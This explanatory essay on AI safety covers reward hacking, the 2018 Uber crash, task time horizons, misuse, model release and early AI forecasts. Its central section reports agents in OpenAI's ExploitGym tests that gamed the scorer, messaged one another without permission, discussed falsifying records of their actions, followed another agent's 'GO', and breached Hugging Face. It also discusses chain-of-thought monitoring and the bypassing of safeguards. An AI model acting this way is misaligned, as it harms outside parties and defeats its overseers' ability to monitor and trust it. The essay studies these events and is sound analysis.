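Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers wanted that measure to capture. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could disable its camera. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for completing the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced.

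The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

The program behaved this way because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, not because anything had broken down. Points were presumably a reasonable measure of human players, who collect targets on their way to the finish. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) bases its definition on this difference between familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. A substitute measure may work well within a familiar range of behaviour, but a system that pursues it can leave that range and do worse at the real goal. Laidlaw's remedy is to let the system pursue the score while keeping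 it close to the familiar behaviour, and he reports that this outperforms existing methods in realistic settings. However, a program kept close to human play will probably also miss good strategies that no human has tried.

The other three problems can arise even when the designer knows the right objective. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when judging everything it does would take too much time or effort. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but people don't want to answer a question about every object on the floor. The robot has to learn from a few answers and guess the rest.

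Safe exploration matters because reinforcement learning systems learn by trying things out. A robot can usefully experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not have to put a wet mop in an electrical socket to learn that this is dangerous. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. Habits the robot learned in an office could be unsafe on a factory floor, and the robot might give no sign that anything was wrong.

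Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous. When a system only makes recommendations, a person can usually catch a mistake before it does harm. They classify accidents by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what such frameworks leave out. One obvious omission is the people around the machine, who were central to a fatal crash in 2018.

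### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had registered. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

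| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
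| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, and a rough calculation from the software's braking limits suggests that it could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, and it discarded those positions every time it reclassified the object. It therefore treated Herzberg, as she walked across the road, as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along another lane.

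The design of Uber's software also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to a safety board finding quoted in Fortune (2019). The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision, but it did not brake. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, its engineers had added a one-second delay, during which the software would check the danger or the human operator would take over. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alarm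 and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

This design relied on the operator to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the car, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

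However, people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. Safety researchers call this automation complacency, and the board described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of it. Uber should have expected it, but had removed several protections:

- It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- It could check recordings of how operators behaved, but rarely did.
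- It had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them.

The board blamed these decisions on an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving such tests. It noted that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk and had taken drugs that can impair judgment.

Uber's software was experimental, so everyone involved should have expected it to fail sometimes. The board pointed out that the danger depended on the safeguards. If a second operator had been watching the road, the same software errors might have led only to a near miss. A malfunction is therefore a property of the whole system, including the people who supervise the machine and the organisation that decides how they work.

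### How long a task can AI complete?

How closely people need to supervise a system depends partly on how often it fails. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this for agents by giving them tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. This length is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much faster.

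Progress on this measure has been very rapid. METR's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about three and a half minutes at 50% success. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, is at least 16 hours at the same success rate, but only about three hours at 80% success.

Someone who gives the model ten three-hour tasks should expect about two failures, and won't know in advance which tasks will fail. The model may still be worth using if they can check each result in a few minutes, but it's a poor choice if checking takes as long as doing the work or if a failure does damage they can't undo.

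Many jobs require much better than 80%. METR's curve makes the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length *t*, so with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, the odds are (16/*t*)^*k*. Success at 80% means odds of four to one. Putting *t* = 3 into the formula then gives a *k* of about 0.83, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
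| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 95% | About 27 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations from two rounded figures, not measurements. If the true 50% figure is above 16 hours and the 80% figure is right, the curve is flatter and those three times are even shorter. Still, they illustrate how a model can complete some tasks that take a person two working days but be too unreliable to do a half-hour task unsupervised when errors would have serious consequences.

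METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs enough tasks that are long enough for the best models to fail. With too few, the estimate depends heavily on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the test as well as the model's ability.

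The measure also counts all failures the same, whether an agent gives up or breaks into somebody else's computers. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 how different those two failures can be.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each of the 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave the agents fewer safeguards than its commercial products have. It intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

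According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary of the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026).

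Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. Their behaviour seems to have begun with impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

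METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder had reported in July that they broke in to steal solutions, and OpenAI's August account still describes the search for answers online as a primary driver. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents already had their flags. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained a flag.

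This is reward hacking, as with the boat. But the boat program exploited points the game actually awarded, whereas the agents were trying to satisfy a rule they had wrongly inferred. They also caused side effects for a company unconnected to the test.

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but took part anyway. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused. Of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

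The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or products.

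The incident is relevant to the argument over instrumental goals because it shows what some agents did after real training. Agents with different tasks collected credentials, information and access that might be useful to any of them, which is roughly what Omohundro's theory of resource-seeking predicts. They did much less to protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and others deliberately ended their runs to send information back to the group. This is consistent with instrumental reasoning if their goal had become the group's success, but not with the simple view that every agent tries to keep itself running.

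### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Like Uber, OpenAI had safeguards that it was not using. Its software monitored chains of thought during many training runs, but OpenAI did not run it on these tests. There were also warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, and in early July, agent activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but the people in charge did not understand the significance of the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

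Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI could still stop the agents, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But that ability is of little use to people who haven't noticed what their system is doing, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

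OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one people get. This was her personal opinion. Her team's report cannot show whether she is right, because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

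The investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Scalable oversight, a problem illustrated in 2016 with an example about sweet wrappers, limited what investigators could learn about a real attack ten years later.

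Other developers have had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. These cases make it hard to blame one careless company, but they don't show how often such failures happen. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and companies are more likely to examine and disclose serious failures than uneventful tests.

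### Can developers reduce these failures?

Developers can often fix a particular failure once they understand it. After the crash in Tempe, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also put a second operator back in each car, started monitoring operators' attention in real time, and re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. Uber told the safety board that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune.

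OpenAI reports similarly encouraging results. The July tests lacked the instructions and controls that its commercial products have. When OpenAI added those used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks fell, in some cases by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

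Both results suggest that the July failures were avoidable, but neither shows that the next one will be. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July failures, so it was looking for behaviour it already knew about. A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent set up the main message board that the others joined.

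Monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. In July they did so openly, even when discussing how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. It suggested that the models may have been this open because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If developers rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, the models might learn to write it without behaving any better.

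A more lasting solution would change what the models learn. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the testing system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. It also thinks the unauthorised messages came from training that allowed agents to cooperate. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. It is now expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the apparent cause directly, but OpenAI has not yet reported how well it works on new kinds of failure.

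Developers also rate the risks of their own models, usually in a system card, a document they publish with a new release. These ratings often cover what a model can do. In August, for example, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra models might have critical capabilities in cyberattack. Such ratings are useful, but they don't measure how often a model will do something nobody asked for. OpenAI also produced the figures on its own safeguards. METR did not check them, since its investigation excluded both the safeguards and the planned repairs.

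## Can misuse be prevented once a capable system exists?

Developers can make misuse harder, and catch some of the people who try, as long as the model runs on their own computers. Once anyone can download the model, developers can do very little. How much this matters depends on how much AI helps people who want to cause harm, and so far it seems to have helped hackers more than novice biologists.

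### The forecasts of 2018

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out their conclusions. It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and divided the threats into digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked evidence).

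Much of their reasoning was about the cost of labour. A fraudster can send one crude message to a million people, or spend days researching a wealthy victim and write something she will believe. The tailored message works far better, but it takes skill and time. If AI does the research and the writing, the fraudster no longer has to choose between quality and scale. Brundage and colleagues drew several predictions from this and from other properties of AI:

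- Familiar attacks would become cheaper, so more people would carry them out, more often and against more targets.
- New attacks would appear that no person could manage unaided, such as imitating a particular voice or steering every drone in a swarm. Attackers would also exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
- Attacks would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

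They made all of this conditional on defences failing to keep up.

The digital forecasts have held up best. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people intervening at a few decision points. The hackers got into only a small number of their targets, and the model's reports of success were sometimes false. These figures come from Anthropic alone, but the case closely matches the prediction that AI would do skilled work for attackers.

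The case fits the prediction about tracing less well. An attacker who rents a model from a company leaves evidence with that company, and Anthropic noticed these hackers because they were using its computers, which recorded their requests.

Models have improved since then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei cites his company's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the most capable models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also skilled at hacking, although nobody had directed them to attack it.

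Brundage and colleagues expected realistic videos of political leaders saying things they had never said. While Brundage and colleagues were writing, face-swapped videos, known as deepfakes, began to spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a fake video of President Zelensky of Ukraine surrendering among the notable incidents since. People clearly make such videos, but it is much harder to tell how many minds they change.

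The forecasts of physical attacks have been the least accurate so far. In one fictional scenario, an assassin hid a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which recognised a finance minister and drove towards her. No publicly known attack resembles this. Islamic State had already attacked people with cheap hobby drones by 2018, without needing much AI. Autonomous weapons have mainly belonged to states.

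Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations: policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, the field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. These modest recommendations don't stop anyone from building or publishing anything.

They were bolder in questioning whether researchers should publish everything. They suggested assessing the risks of some results before publication and sharing others only with trusted organisations. A developer could also sell access to a system without handing it over. They doubted that restricting access to code would be enough, because some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code. They also warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial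 secrecy.

### How much do models help a novice in a laboratory?

Many people worry more about biological misuse than hacking, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. Amodei thinks biological risks may soon follow the digital ones. Language models already do well on written biology tests, but making a virus also takes practical skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with the practical part. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.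 Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

The main measure was whether participants could complete a sequence of three tasks that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

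The models were more useful for some tasks than others. They gave workable instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the people with access to models succeeded, against 55% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

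However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that using a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that models reduce the chance of success. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people with models than without them also reached the step. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

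Novices gain much more from AI models when the whole task is on a computer than when it requires laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though novices with and without models scored about the same on a test of long written answers about virology. The contrast with laboratory work suggests that practical skill is still an obstacle, and that a beginner can do less with a model than its test scores imply.

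Real attackers would face some difficulties that the participants did not, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But they might be trained biologists and could use newer models. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Should everyone have the technology?

OpenAI's founders started from the idea that the way to prevent misuse was to give AI to many people rather than limit who could have it. In 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether their freely available work would empower someone like Dr. Evil, the film villain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, and that a great many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes Musk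 as saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

This works only where defending is about as easy as attacking. A program that finds software flaws is as useful to a company repairing them as to a thief exploiting them, and the company wins if it runs the program first and its customers install the repair. Brundage and colleagues expected large companies to manage this and small firms, poorer states and individuals to fall behind. In one of their scenarios, criminals adopt the same flaw-finding tools a year or two after big companies do. Most updated computers resist the attack, but older phones and household devices do not.

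Biology is even less favourable to defenders, because a thousand well-meaning people with excellent biology models would need months to develop and distribute a vaccine against a pathogen released by one person.

Another argument for openness does not depend on defence being easy. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few people create general AI and decide its values. A developer that keeps a powerful model to itself prevents outsiders from misusing it, but not its own staff or its government.

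Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, asked what developers should be open about. He thought that the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good in the long term too. But sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities might make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A team with a year's lead that needs six months to make its system safe can do that work and still finish first. If publishing everything has cut its lead to a month, a rival that skips the safety work will probably finish before it.

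Bostrom's distinction also applies to misuse. Publishing a way to make models refuse dangerous requests usually gives an attacker little, whereas publishing a capable model gives him the tool itself. Developers can therefore share safety research freely and still be careful about releasing models, although safety research and models are sometimes hard to separate.

OpenAI gradually abandoned its founders' position. The change became visible in 2019, when OpenAI declined to publish a language model called GPT-2. By 2023, according to Fortune, Altman was warning that open-source development could undermine safeguards because it lets users modify the models. Fortune also reported that Musk complained that year that OpenAI had become "closed source".

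### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and could continue almost any opening for a page or so. It usually needed several attempts to produce a good passage, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, produce abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and fraud. The company published a much smaller version, called this an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

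In May OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions in stages. A larger version has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
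|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model, which was twice as large again, 6.91. The small gain from the last doubling was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported at the release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

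OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's writing, but said that this was not good enough to use by itself. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 genuine ones, so more than four in five of the flagged posts would be genuine.

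Some researchers thought the affair was publicity. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called it a fear-mongering stunt. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia argued that secrecy hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the work. The digital rights group EFF said OpenAI could have handled the release much better, but took no side on whether it should have withheld the model. OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report, replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad.

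The great deal of attention OpenAI received doesn't show that its fears were insincere. A better criticism is that nobody could tell from the experiment whether withholding the model had worked, because there was no comparison case in which GPT-2 was released all at once. The delay may have given people time to prepare, GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, or criminals may have used it without anyone noticing.

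The experiment revealed more about how long one developer can delay others by withholding a model. By August 2019 Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate, had recreated it. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much, but thought the staged release set a useful precedent. By November other developers had released larger models.

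OpenAI had expected some of this. It wrote in February that other researchers could reproduce its results, and that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". It wasn't calling for a slowdown, but it recognized that withholding a model is different from slowing the field, and that rivals can undo the withholding by reproducing the model.

### Safeguards on a hosted model

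Leading developers now mostly follow one of the suggestions from 2018. They keep the trained model on their own computers, and customers send it requests. This lets a developer protect it in several ways:

- **Refusal:** During training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The model learns to refuse many requests it has never seen, but not all of them.
- **Filters:** Separate programs check each request before the model receives it, and each answer before the user does. Developers can update them without retraining the model.
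- **Vetted access:** The developer gives certain abilities only to people who show that they have a good reason to use them.
- **Bans:** Staff and software look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts responsible.

Vetting users helps with a problem the other measures can't solve. A request to find the flaws in a hospital's network looks the same whether it comes from the hospital's security team or from a thief, so a filter can't stop the thief without also blocking the team that protects the hospital. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model with "Critical" cyberattack abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests of this kind, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities.

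Independent testers have found that these safeguards help but do not stop a determined expert. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had examined. Its experts needed hours to do this for some newer models, compared with minutes in the past.

People who keep trying are much more likely to get past a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer bans them after ten attempts, their chance falls to just under 10%. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so both figures are probably too low, but the difference between them shows why bans are worth having even when the other safeguards are good.

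In the 2025 espionage case, hackers got past Claude's training to refuse and entered some of their targets before Anthropic's monitoring stopped them. Such monitoring works better against a long campaign than against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

### When anyone can download the model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. GPT-2 became one, as have many much more capable models since. Users run these models on their own machines, so the developer cannot see their requests, check who they are or close their accounts. Users can also leave out any filters. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, but users can train it further until it no longer does, much as the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 to write propaganda. If the developer later finds a serious danger, it cannot take back the copies.

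A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to undo, but someone who has the missing material can put it back. It also does little to prevent hacking, because the skills a model needs to break software are largely the same ones it needs to write and repair it.

The weights of a hosted model can become public without the developer's consent. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on the company's own computers, planning to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Restricting users therefore works only while the developer can prevent outsiders from stealing the weights and staff from leaking them.

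Even if a developer's security is perfect, its rivals catch up. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in January, people will probably be able to download an open-weight model with a similar ability around May. From then on, even good safeguards on the closed model matter much less, because an attacker can use the open one.

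The estimate is an average for general ability, so particular abilities may spread faster or slower. An open-weight developer might also decide not to publish a model it considers dangerous. The largest models need expensive computers, which keeps out some amateurs but not a state or a rich criminal gang.

Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them. A software company with early access to a restricted model could find and repair many flaws in its products before attackers had the same help. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment probably couldn't replace it in time, and four months is very little time to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Restricting a model therefore protects much better against some kinds of misuse than others, and it gives almost no protection to people who don't know they should be preparing.

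Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test all models above a certain size before release for dangers including cyberattack and biological weapons, and that governments have the power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. He also wants strong security standards to protect the weights. His company sells hosted models and competes with open-weight ones, so it might gain from such rules, but the proposal addresses the weaknesses of safeguards that developers add afterwards. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's computers. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, no order can withdraw it, so these models have to pass the test before anyone publishes them, and the rule has to bind developers in every country that produces them.

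## Was the alarm of the 2010s premature or self-serving?

Sceptics in the 2010s said that the danger from AI was too distant to work on, and that the people warning about it were mistaking success at narrow tasks for intelligence, distracting everyone from more pressing matters, and standing to gain from the fear they spread. They were right that superintelligence was not about to arrive, but many badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Self-interest explains little of the alarm of the 2010s, but the charge is more serious in 2026, when one of the companies that warns about AI is worth about $1.5 trillion.

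### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument for waiting. He told an interviewer in February 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined colonists dying of pollution there hundreds of years in the future, and said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He repeated the comparison in March 2016 but added, according to Fortune (2016), that he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject.

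Ng argued that nobody can do useful safety work on a machine whose design nobody knows, just as an engineer in 1900 could have done very little about computer viruses. He did not claim that dangerous AI was impossible. Stuart Russell replied by comparing AI developers to people already working hard to move the human race to Mars without asking what it would breathe there.

Ng's claim about productive work was soon proved wrong. Sixteen months after the interview, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published their list of accident problems, which researchers could study in existing programs. One of those problems, reward hacking, was central to the attack on Hugging Face ten years later. Researchers could therefore start early, although they haven't yet solved the problem.

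The first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), was more moderate. Its panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and said that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to do so soon. The first judgement was correct, but the second looks less secure now that agents work on tasks for hours or even days. It's debatable whether these agents' goals are self-sustaining, though, because people start the runs and can end them.

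### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes, he had a single question sent to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them answered:

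| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded from his survey that few experts saw AI as a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey and was worried all the same. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had never asked the experts whether they saw AI as a threat. They added that he could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. When Bostrom asked leading researchers about the effects of human-level AI, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad or extremely bad.

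Dafoe and Russell were right that a person can think a danger is forty years away and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. They were less convincing when they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that eminent experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that they usually are. Experts can also expect a technology too soon, as with commercial fusion power, which physicists have been waiting for since the 1950s.

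Etzioni replied in November 2016 that time would tell. The ten-year period in his survey ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as all 80 respondents had expected. The 25-year mark falls in 2041.

### When researchers expected human-level machines

Other surveys asked for dates. Vincent Müller and Bostrom published one in 2014 that asked about AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition quoted in World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues, including Dafoe, set a harder standard by asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They published that survey in 2017, asked almost the same questions in 2022, and in 2023 put them to 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors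 on the Future of AI* (2024). In spring 2026 a panel of experts answered a similar question for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last column of the table gives the median, or middle, answer.

| Survey | Standard the machines must meet | Year by which experts saw a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, published 2014 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 (2050 among the most cited researchers) |
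| Grace and colleagues, published 2017 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | About 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| The same survey, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if such AI arrives before 2100 |

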